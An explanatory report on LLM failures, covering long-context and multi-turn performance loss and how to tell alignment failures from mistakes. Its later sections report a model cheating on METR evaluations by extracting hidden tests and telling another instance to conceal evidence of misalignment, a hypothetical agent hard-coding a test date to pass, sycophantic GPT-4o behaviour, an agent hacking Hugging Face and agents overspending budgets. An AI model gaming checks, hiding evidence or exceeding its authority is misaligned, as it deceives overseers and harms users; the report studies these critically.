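Most of the tests were versions of "needle in a haystack", in which researchers hide one sentence, the needle, in a long text and ask about it. The usual version is easy because the question and the needle share distinctive words. Chroma wrote needles that varied in how closely they matched the question. For example, the question might ask for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, and the needle might advise writing every week. The researchers kept each question and needle the same while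 changing the length of the surrounding text, so a harder question could not explain any drop in performance on longer texts. They tested eight lengths and 11 needle positions.

Performance fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the needle (the sentence containing the answer) was less similar to the question. The needle's position made no notable difference in this task. Some tests also included distractors, sentences that almost answer the question, such as one giving a professor's advice when the question asked for a classmate's. One distractor reduced accuracy and four reduced it further, especially in long texts. When distractors were present, GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 more often replied that they could find no answer.

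A more realistic test used 306 questions about past conversations. One version gave the model the whole chat history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and the other gave it only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. One question asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the chat did not contain the dates, although they were there. An "I don't know" can therefore also be a case of context confusion. The long histories sometimes contained distractors as well as unrelated material, so this test doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of distractors.

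Position did matter when the models had to copy text. Chroma asked them to reproduce sequences of up to 10,000 words in which every word was the same, such as "apple", except one, such as "apples". All the models became less accurate as the sequence grew, and they placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the beginning. The benefit of moving a policy to the start of a prompt may therefore depend on what the assistant has to do with the policy.

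The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information* reports similar losses on NoLiMa, a benchmark from LMU Munich and Adobe Research that also avoids matching keywords. Chroma does not claim to know why length has this effect. It is especially hard to explain why models in its tests found the needle more easily when the researchers had randomly shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when the text made sense.

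### One instruction in several messages

Models also lose track of conversations that fit easily into the context window. The best-known evidence is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

The researchers took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces called shards. One instruction asks how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt in an hour, so the total grows by 12 an hour, and the answer is five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three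 hours, and must then abandon that answer.

The researchers tested each model in three settings:

- It received the original instruction in one message.
- It received all the pieces in one message, as a list of bullet points.
- It received the pieces over several messages, at most one at a time.

The bullet-point version is the control. Splitting an instruction changes its wording and could lose information. If that caused a lower score, models would also do badly with the bullet-point version.

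In most of the split conversations, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces of the problem, and at each turn it picked the one that fitted best and reworded it to suit the conversation. The model under test was not told that more information was coming. Whenever it proposed a complete answer, the system extracted and scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or no pieces were left. A model could therefore make several attempts at a problem in a split conversation but only one with a single message, which should have helped it when the problem was split.

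The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks, with ten runs for each combination of model, instruction and setting, or more than 200,000 simulated conversations in all. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, had these average scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
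| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables of data | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The scores for captions and summaries measure quality on a sliding scale, so they can't be compared with the pass rates for the other tasks.

Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came in separate messages, with an average drop of 39%. When all the pieces came in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so lost information and awkward wording explain little of the drop.

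The 39% is a relative drop averaged over tasks and models, not a drop of 39 percentage points. The same paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of about 28%, so the size of the effect seems to depend on how one averages the scores. Breunig misreads two of the figures as scores, reporting that OpenAI's o3 dropped from 98.1 to 64.1. They are the percentages of its original performance that o3 kept in the bullet-point and split settings.

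### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do a task, or that it does the task less consistently. Laban and colleagues separate the two by running each instruction repeatedly. Aptitude, A, is the 90th percentile of the scores, which represents a good run. Unreliability, U, is the distance between a good run and a bad one:

A = P₉₀

U = P₉₀ − P₁₀

Suppose a tester runs one summarisation task 11 times in each setting. When the 11 scores are sorted, the 10th percentile is the second lowest and the 90th is the second highest. The scores in this table are invented.

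| Setting | Scores | Average | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 80, 84, 86, 88, 90, 90, 90, 92, 94, 96, 100 | 90 | 96 | 96 − 84 = 12 |
| Several messages | 20, 28, 40, 50, 60, 62, 70, 74, 80, 86, 90 | 60 | 86 | 86 − 28 = 58 |

The average falls by a third, but aptitude falls only from 96 to 86. Most of the change is in unreliability, which rises almost fivefold. The model can still produce a good summary in conversation but often doesn't.

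The real results had the same pattern. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. In conversation, a good run and a bad run of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. With a single message, the stronger models were also more reliable, but in conversation all 15 were about equally unreliable. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost track of the conversation as badly as the others.

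Aptitude is a generous measure for tasks that a model either passes or fails. Each run scores 0 or 100, and with the usual percentile calculation, two successes in ten runs give an aptitude of 100. A model that always succeeds when given the task in one message, but only one time in five in conversation, would show no loss of aptitude. The small fall in aptitude therefore shows only that models could still sometimes solve the tasks.

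### Early guesses

Laban and colleagues looked for causes in the conversation records. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they proposed their first full answer in the first fifth of a conversation, and 64.4 when they did so in the last fifth. Answers also grew as conversations went on, because models kept parts of earlier attempts that no longer fitted. Correct Python programs written in conversation were 27% longer than those written from one message.

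Models also neglected the middle of the conversation. In the summarisation task, the simulated user supplied new documents with each message. After eight messages, 20% of the citations in the models' summaries pointed to documents from the eighth message, compared with 8% each for the second and third.

These are correlations, so early attempts may cause failure, or models may be more likely to guess early on problems they would have got wrong anyway. A separate translation test supports the explanation based on guessing. The user supplied a German document two sentences at a time and asked each time for an English translation of everything so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. A new sentence adds to a translation without making the earlier part wrong, so the models had no early guess to revise. The loss seems to occur only when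 later information changes the whole answer.

For such tasks, splitting an instruction into just two messages made the same two models unreliable in a test of 31 instructions. Splitting it into eight was not much worse.

### What recaps and lower temperature achieved

Laban and colleagues tested whether repeating the facts would solve the problem, as it should if the only difficulty were that they were scattered across messages. In the "recap" version, the user restated all the pieces in a final message. In the "snowball" version, every message repeated everything the user had revealed so far. The table gives average scores over four tasks.

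| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Several messages | With final recap | With snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss. Its last message contains the same facts as the bullet-point control, but GPT-4o scored 90.9 when given only that list and 76.6 when the list came after an unsuccessful conversation, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering the score. A final recap is also hard to use in a real application, where the last message can't be identified in advance. The snowball version could be used there, but it helped less.

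Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability much less in conversation than with single messages. GPT-4o's unreliability with a single message fell from 17.8 at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature zero. In conversation, it was still about 30 when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature zero. Even at that setting, rounding can change a token, and in a conversation that can alter every later message.

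Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when the current one has gone wrong. A user can ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it so far, then paste the result into a new chat. This gives the model the facts in one message, without its earlier answers.

### Do the model's own replies cause the loss?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of those earlier answers directly. They took finished conversations from the same benchmark and replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again.

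The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.027 across 2,973 conversations and by 0.069 in a smaller set of 264. To check whether a shorter context could explain the gain, the researchers replaced each original reply with "Acknowledged" repeated to the same length. The gain was almost the same, at 0.068, so the content of the replies mattered and not just their length.

The average effect is small, but it combines larger effects in both directions, because a model's earlier replies can contain useful work as well as bad guesses. Li and colleagues therefore selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with a single message, and replaced the model's replies one at a time. Most replacements made no difference, but in 63.7% of these conversations at least one improved the result.

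That percentage probably overstates how often a single reply caused the failure. Each conversation had about six chances to improve, and the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, some of which might have gone better on a second attempt even if no reply had been changed. The experiment still gives better evidence of cause than the original correlations, because the researchers changed the replies and observed the result. It suggests that early guesses harm some conversations but do not explain most of the average loss.

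### Simulated users and newer models

The simulated user is GPT-4o-mini with a list of facts, and it behaves differently from a real customer. A person who sees the answer "three hours" may object that some of the snowballs melt, whereas the simulated user moves on to the next fact. That could make the experiment too pessimistic. But real people also change their minds, give up or forget to mention something important, while the simulated user always reveals everything. Laban and colleagues think their figures underestimate the problem for this reason, but it is impossible to tell from a simulation which effect is larger.

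Simulation errors are a smaller concern, since they disadvantaged the tested model in less than 2% of the conversations the researchers inspected. The tasks were all in English and had fairly definite solutions, so the results may not apply to creative writing or open-ended advice.

Another objection is that the tests penalize models for a reasonable decision. A model that is given an incomplete question, with no sign that more information is coming, may be right to assume something and answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that training for helpfulness encourages this, because people tend to rate evasive replies poorly. This justifies an early guess but not a wrong final answer, because the model has every fact it needs by the last message.

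The effect also appears in models newer than the original 15. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the tests with models from GPT-5 onward, the drop was 33%, down from 39%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues found a larger loss in GPT-5.2, although they arranged the pieces in a logical order to avoid confusing the model. Its average over four tasks fell from about 91 to 48.5. In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported that the loss varied widely between tasks and between the five models they covered, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. A model's score with a single message did not predict how well it did in a conversation. A shop choosing an assistant should therefore test it in conversations like its customers' own rather than rely on a standard benchmark score.

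### Rebuilding the request

Liu, Zhu and colleagues think the main problem is that models misunderstand what the user wants. They separate understanding a request from carrying it out:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation so far, R is a response, and the sum runs over all the user's possible intentions I. P(I | C) is the probability that the model infers intention I from the conversation, and P(R | I) is the probability that it gives response R once that intention is clear. If GPT-5.2 solves 91% of the tasks it understands and none of those it misunderstands, its score of 48.5% in conversation would mean that it understood about 53% of the requests.

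One attempt to improve the understanding step puts a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and writes a single, complete request in the user's voice. The assistant sees only this request. In the shop example, the mediator might write, "I bought a scarf on 12 March and would like to return it today, 5 April. Is that possible?"

The mediator follows a short set of rules. Another model, the refiner, produced them by comparing failed conversations with the original instructions for the same tasks, using five examples per task. One rule is to collect facts and figures only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies.

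| Model | Original instruction | Several messages | Rebuilt request | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

The paper reports 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with the original instruction, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. This report uses 91.1 to calculate the share recovered.

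Other ways of managing the conversation helped much less. With GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary summary raised the average score from 53.6 to 54.7, and a memory tool that stored and retrieved facts about the user raised it to 56.5. On database queries, the summary lowered the score from 52.5 to 44.9, perhaps because it left out details that a query needs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models had failed to work out how to apply the facts, and had not simply forgotten them.

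The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that rebuilding the request helps partly because it removes the assistant's earlier replies, including bad guesses. Laban and colleagues' control also suggests that the requests were not very ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four tasks when it received the user's pieces as a plain list, without a mediator. The two experiments differ in some details, but the score with the mediator was much lower, at 73.9, so the rewriting may have lost or distorted some information.

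Setti and colleagues propose a different explanation, that the model has no indication of which messages in a conversation matter most. They scored each of the user's messages for relevance, labelled it "confirmed" or "uncertain", and gave the model the labelled history before its final answer. This improved results for all three models they tested, by up to 37.7%. The labels were not always sensible. In one example, the method labelled the message containing the actual question "uncertain". The improvement may come partly from repeating the history at the end, as a recap does.

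### Did the models lose any ability?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that models get lost because the conversation is ambiguous, not because they lack ability, and that larger models or better training alone cannot solve the problem. As evidence, they say that models of every size lose about 60% of their performance in Laban and colleagues' data. That figure appears to be the share of performance the models kept, so the loss was about 40%.

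The claim about ability has good support, because the same models solved most of the tasks when all the facts came in one message, and often solved them in conversation too. The claim about training has much weaker support. The user had given all the information by the end of these tests, so missing information does not explain the failures.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, offer direct evidence that training can help. They gave one copy of each model the full task in a single message, then trained a second copy, which received the same task over several messages, to imitate the first copy's answers. After training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance in conversation. Because no stronger model supplied the answers, the models must already have been able to solve the tasks, and the training taught them to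 do so when the facts arrived gradually.

Whether the original errors count as capability failures depends on which ability is meant. The models could do the arithmetic, write the queries and call the tools, but they could not reliably keep a request up to date as the user added to it. An assistant needs that ability as much as the others. The shop's assistant can count to 30, but the customer with the scarf also needs it to count from the corrected date.

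## When is a wrong output an alignment failure and not just a mistake?

Suppose the shop's assistant correctly works out that a customer bought her coat 45 days ago, but approves a refund because she insists.

A developer who calls this an alignment failure has to show that somebody intended a different output and that the model could have produced it. Both can be hard to show, because the shop and the customer wanted opposite things and nobody can directly observe whether a model could have produced an output it didn't produce.

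### Instruction, intent and limits

An output can go against the literal instruction, the user's intent, or the limits set by a developer or the law. Each row of the table shows an output that goes against only one of these.

| Customer's message | What the assistant does | Literal instruction | User's intent | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me in one sentence if I can return this" | Gives the right answer in three paragraphs | Missed | Met | Met |
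| "Cancel my orders", a minute after ordering two scarves by mistake | Cancels the scarves and a coat ordered last week | Met | Missed | Met |
| "Refund my coat", on day 45 | Approves the refund | Met | Met | Missed |

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives a more serious example of missed intent (OpenAI, 2025). A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

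Limits can also conflict. Suppose a shop's system prompt tells the assistant to refuse every refund request made after 30 days, but the law gives buyers of faulty goods longer. If the assistant refuses to refund a coat with a broken zip on day 45, it keeps to the shop's limit but breaks the legal one.

The same wrong output can have different causes. An assistant might wrongly approve a refund on day 45 because it gave in to pressure or because it could not subtract dates. If it could not subtract dates, the shop should give it a date calculator instead of changing how it responds to pressure.

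### A test from the Codex paper

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Codex, an early model for writing code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They also proposed a test for what they called intent misalignment. A model is misaligned in a particular case if it produces output B when the user would prefer output A, and if both of these conditions hold:

- The model is capable of producing A.
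- The model is capable of distinguishing cases where the user wants A from cases where the user wants B.

The test does not require any claim about motives. In the coat example, the shop has the role of the user, A is a refusal and B is an approval. A tester could submit the same request without the insistence. If the assistant refuses, it is capable of A. The tester could then show it the original conversation and ask what the shop's policy requires. A correct answer would be evidence that it can distinguish the two cases.

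The Codex researchers applied the test to bugs by giving the model code to continue and instructing it to write correct code. Codex wrote buggy code more often when the code it was given contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors or single-character typos, than when that code was good. This is unsurprising, because careless code in the public collections used for pretraining is probably followed by more careless code.

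"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" cites the lower bug rate after good code as evidence that Codex could do better. It has less evidence that Codex could tell whether the user wanted correct code. It assumes that a little extra training would enable the model to detect an instruction to write correct code, and infers that the model already had this ability.

They also discussed another possible explanation, that the buggy code was so unlike the training data that it disrupted the model. Codex would then have been unable to write good code in those cases, which would make the result a robustness failure. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor because the training data, which came from GitHub, contained plenty of poor code.

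Later results gave the rival explanation more support. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a similar experiment with four models from the CodeGen and InCoder families. The table gives the range of their pass rates on two sets of programming problems.

| Code supplied in the prompt | Buggy-HumanEval | Buggy-FixEval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct partial program | 41.1–54.9% | 24.1–37.8% |
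| Partial program with a potential bug | 0.5–3.1% | 1.2–4.3% |
| No partial program | 3.9–9.3% | 2.9–8.6% |

The researchers suggest that the models overlook small changes in the code or fall back on patterns common in their training data. They also suggest that the models cannot work around a bug because good public code rarely contains examples of this. If either explanation is right, these were mostly capability failures.

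The table also shows that whether the models seem misaligned depends heavily on which results are compared. After a correct start, the models could solve about half of the HumanEval problems. When they had to write the whole program themselves, they could solve fewer than one in ten, so for most problems they could not have written a good program simply by ignoring the buggy code. These models are very old, and the percentages can't be used to judge current coding agents. The experiment still shows why a drop in quality after a bad prompt is not enough to establish misalignment.

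### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of a good answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

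OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described such behaviour as a side effect of trying to make the model useful and supportive. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". He compares OpenAI's longer account to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. The comparison fits because OpenAI could trace the behaviour to a particular update and restore the earlier version.

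The update clearly did not behave as OpenAI intended, but whether it meets the Codex test is less clear. The earlier version was less sycophantic, but that shows only what a closely related model could do. OpenAI also planned to change its system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. If a new prompt alone had stopped the sycophancy, that would have shown that the updated model could give better answers.

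A tester can get more direct evidence by changing one detail of a conversation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example from the edition of 29 October 2026. A user who said "I'm a committed Democrat" in an earlier conversation now asks about a US Supreme Court decision. OpenAI wants the model to report both supporters' and critics' views, because stating a political allegiance is not a request for slanted news. A tester could ask the same question with and without the remark. If only the version with the remark produces a slanted answer, the model is capable of a balanced one. If it also gives a balanced answer when the user asks for one, it can respond to that preference too.

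OpenAI was still adjusting this behaviour 18 months after the GPT-4o update. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a change to GPT-6 in ChatGPT, also dated 29 October 2026, that was meant to reduce overly flattering language.

### Satisfying the scorer instead of the task

Sycophancy can earn a user's approval without serving the user well. A similar problem occurs when an automatic test decides whether a model has succeeded. Suppose the refund program contains the faulty `<`, and a developer asks a coding agent to make it pass tests for days 29, 30 and 31 of order A17. The agent replaces the calculation with this:

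```python
def refund_allowed(order, today):
    return today != date(2026, 4, 2)
```

Day 31 falls on 2 April, so the function approves the refund on days 29 and 30, refuses it on day 31 and passes every test. It would also approve a refund a year later. The agent followed the literal instruction to pass the tests but missed the developer's intent. It could almost certainly have written `<=`, which is simpler. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) attributes such behaviour in code models to a tension between pretraining, which favours performance, and alignment methods, which impose constraints. This tension can lead a model to exploit cues in its context in ways its developers did not intend.

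The rewarded guessing that helps explain hallucination is a milder case, because a model that guesses on a test is still answering the question.

### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

Exploiting a scorer can also make it hard to tell what a model can do. In June 2026 the research group METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person would need, not by how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

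METR defined cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

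How testers count cheating attempts can decide the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, solving four honestly, failing three and cheating on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the tester discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if they count as successes. The model therefore falls short of a 20-hour horizon by the first method and exceeds it by the other two. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed much more than this.

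| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

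Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, while counting it as success assumes an ability the model did not demonstrate. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the discarded ones.

The result of the Codex test depends on which output was wanted. If METR wanted an honest solution, nobody knows whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have produced one, so some of the cheating may have been due to a lack of ability. But METR would also have preferred an honest, incomplete attempt to an exploit, and a model can nearly always submit an incomplete attempt. An attempt can therefore be both a capability failure and an alignment failure, because the model could not do the task and broke the rules when it could have reported that it was unable to do it.

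It is harder to establish whether the model could tell wanted from unwanted behaviour. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so some instructions may have left the rules unclear. But in some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This suggests that the model could tell permitted from forbidden actions in those incidents, though not necessarily in each of METR's tasks.

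METR found it reassuring that the bad behaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR would be more worried if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to evade detection. It says that finding out whether such models cheated less or just hid it better would require deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

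### Acting beyond what was authorised

Agents can also overstep a limit by doing something nobody permitted. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a principle to the Model Spec in September 2025 that an agent should act only within an agreed scope, which covers permitted actions, subgoals and costs. Under another principle, the agent should minimise side effects and tell the user about irreversible ones.

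Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several examples from the October 2026 edition. In one, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours before booking a business trip to London, and must then stay within both, even if going over would benefit the user. In another, a user asks it to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, although the literal instruction seems to allow it. It must report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

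The Codex test is fairly easy to apply here because the limit is explicit. An agent that writes "this hotel takes the total to $4,200, but the location is better" and books it has recognised the budget and exceeded it. It could have stopped and asked. An agent that forgets the hotel tax and spends $4,100 has broken the same limit through an arithmetic mistake. A better calculator or a spending cap in the payment system would prevent that mistake. The cap would also stop the deliberate overspending, but the developer would still have reason to check what else the agent does without permission.

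Unauthorised actions can affect people outside the conversation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* links the new Model Spec to growing scrutiny after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. As Mowshowitz describes it, the October 2026 edition of the Spec tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action, and to treat side effects as real even when a task appears to be a simulation or a test.

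### Misaligned goals and execution errors in the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec used to separate failures of intent from ordinary mistakes. The February 2025 edition listed three kinds of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. An assistant had a misaligned goal if it pursued the wrong objective. This could happen because it misunderstood the task, as with the deleted desktop files, or because a third party misled it, for example through instructions hidden in a website. In an execution error, the assistant understood the task but did it badly, for instance by giving the wrong dose of a medicine.

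That edition did not name misalignment itself as a cause of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz's earlier review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, this was a copyediting mistake, and the October 2025 edition does name it.

This category is wider than the Codex test. An assistant that deletes the files because it cannot work out what "clean up" means has a misaligned goal in OpenAI's sense, but it does not meet the Codex test, which requires that the model could tell what the user wanted. The same review calls misaligned goals "a bit of a super-category" and suggests dividing it by the reason the model pursued the wrong thing.

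The current edition no longer makes the distinction. Mowshowitz reports that it now lists third-party manipulation, failures originating with GPT, and harmful instructions from users or developers. He would like to keep misaligned goals separate from execution errors, which would give four categories.

The new list usefully separates attacks by outsiders from requests by the people using the system, since the two need different defences. But it would presumably class both the wrong dose and the exploited test as failures originating with GPT. That grouping is worse by IBM's old standard for a defect class, because better medical knowledge might correct the dose but would do nothing about the exploit.

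### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another way to separate mistakes from misalignment is to run a model many times and see whether it fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether advanced models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting so inconsistently that they pursue no goal at all. They divide error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

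Bias measures how far the model's average output is from the target, and variance measures how much its outputs differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error

where each sum runs over all the questions. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, and a value near 1 means that its errors are almost entirely inconsistent.

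For coding tasks, they record which tests a model's program passes in each run and compare the result with a perfect score. If the model's programs pass a test in a share q of the runs, the error on that test is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)², and the variance is q(1 − q). Suppose three models each write the refund function many times, and a tester checks each version on days 30 and 31.

| Model | Passes day 30 | Passes day 31 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
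|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Models A and B are wrong equally often, but A always makes the same mistake, as if it had written `<` every time. Model C is much more accurate than either, yet has the highest error-incoherence. Error-incoherence describes the pattern of a model's errors, and a high value does not mean the model is bad.

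Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions they used a probability-based version of the decomposition, but other versions gave similar results.

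Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning tends to go with harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, but about the same accuracy.

Model size had mixed effects. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably.

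When o4-mini's answers on GPQA were averaged, the variance was divided by the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If model B behaved this way, averaging five answers would reduce its variance from 0.25 to 0.05. An agent often cannot use this method. For example, it cannot send a payment five times and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of capable models on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support a narrower claim, that on tasks with a known answer, long attempts tend to fail in varied ways. Varied results are weak evidence against a wrong goal, because one goal can produce many results. For example, an agent that always tries to exploit the scorer may find a different weakness on each run and sometimes find none.

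The coding measure would not count a successful exploit as an error. The refund function that checks only for 2 April passes all its tests, so its bias and variance are both zero. Hägele and colleagues recognise this general problem and divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second was negligible in their tasks, but expect it could come to dominate the error as models improve where developers reward the wrong thing. The GPT-4o update is a plausible example, since OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

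Consistent errors are not necessarily alignment failures either. The researchers describe failures dominated by bias as systematic misalignment, but a model that has learned a wrong birthday may repeat it every time. The measure also requires a correct answer for comparison. Open-ended questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being shut down, have no single correct answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied.

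Rare failures can still be serious. By the same arithmetic, an agent that breaks a spending limit in one run out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9. The company whose money it spends would want to prevent that even though the agent kept to the limit in the other nine runs.

### Whose intent counts?

All these tests assume that someone can state the wanted output. In the coat example, the customer wanted a refund, but the shop did not want to give one. In the "cancel my orders" example, the customer never wrote which orders she meant. In longer conversations, the intent may be spread over many messages.

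OpenAI handles conflicting intentions by ranking them. Its release notes give the order of authority as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline, where Root covers the rules that nobody in a conversation can override. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. The shop's 30-day limit therefore outranks the customer's request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it wants models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal independently.

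A ranking of instructions cannot settle what an unclear one means. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. But the Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. For example, a model helping a user compare job offers may use a preference for predictable hours that the user mentioned earlier. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model must make this assumption visible so the user can correct it.

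A user's intentions can also conflict over time. Clubic describes a user who asks the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether this is an exception, then place the order if the user confirms. It should not ask when the user orders cupcakes for a child's class. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, so even a detailed rule leaves room for disagreement about what the user intended.

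Written rules at least give testers something to check. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. A tester can check whether the model asked about the cake without knowing what the user wanted. But the tests measure agreement with OpenAI's account of good behaviour, which may be incomplete or wrong. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

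### How hard should a tester look for the right output?

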